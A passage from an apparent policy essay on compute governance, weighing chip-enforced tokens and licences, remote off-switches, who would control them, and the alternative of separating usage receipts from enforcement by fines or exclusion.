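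One reader objected strongly to the token, arguing that selling coins to people who care about AI safety would be a scam. Someone replied that trading the token was not important and that even the ledger "would not be integral to the scheme", being useful mainly for keeping monitoring separate from control. That seems right, since Ansari describes a RAND design that needs no tokens, in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires.

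Tradable tokens would in effect be permits that the chips enforced. That would solve the problem of collecting payment, but a rich company could still buy up the supply. The proposal mentions tokens that nobody can spend before a set date, as a way to create a market in future computing. An expiry date would do more to discourage hoarding. The record would also show only how much computing somebody had paid for, so members would need another source to find out whether it had produced an accepted model.

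### Who controls the switch

Whoever supplies the tokens, licences or updates that a chip needs to keep running can also stop it. People propose penalties for hoarding partly because they fear that a few companies will hold too much power over AI, but the ability to stop chips remotely could give even more power to whichever government or manufacturer held it.

Ansari considers this objection to remote switches political rather than technical. The switches would give the countries that dominate chip design and production, above all the United States, power over every country that imports chips. China already objects to much milder measures. In July it denounced a plan to add three export-control measures, including the Chip Security Act, to the American defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The comparison with nuclear inspection, which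 advocates of hardware controls like to make, also fails here, because the International Atomic Energy Agency works with the consent of the states it inspects and cannot switch off their reactors.

Monitoring without a switch carries the same risk, though a smaller one. A corrupt government could use a registry of who owns which chips to pressure a company or a university. Established AI companies might also persuade regulators to write rules that keep newcomers out.

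The usual answer is to divide control. Petrie and colleagues would let the parties agree on who sets the rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. But Ansari rates joint cryptographic control of training runs as speculative, because no prototype exists and nobody has worked out what happens when a party stops responding. If every party had a veto, one government could halt everyone's training by withholding its signature.

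Separating evidence from enforcement avoids much of this. Chips could sign receipts without containing an off-switch, and members could respond to a violation with fines, exclusion or the loss of a stake, all of which leave time for an appeal. But a lab willing to accept the penalty could finish its run. That would be tolerable in a scheme for sharing out chips fairly, but probably not in a treaty meant to stop anyone from training a dangerous model even once.
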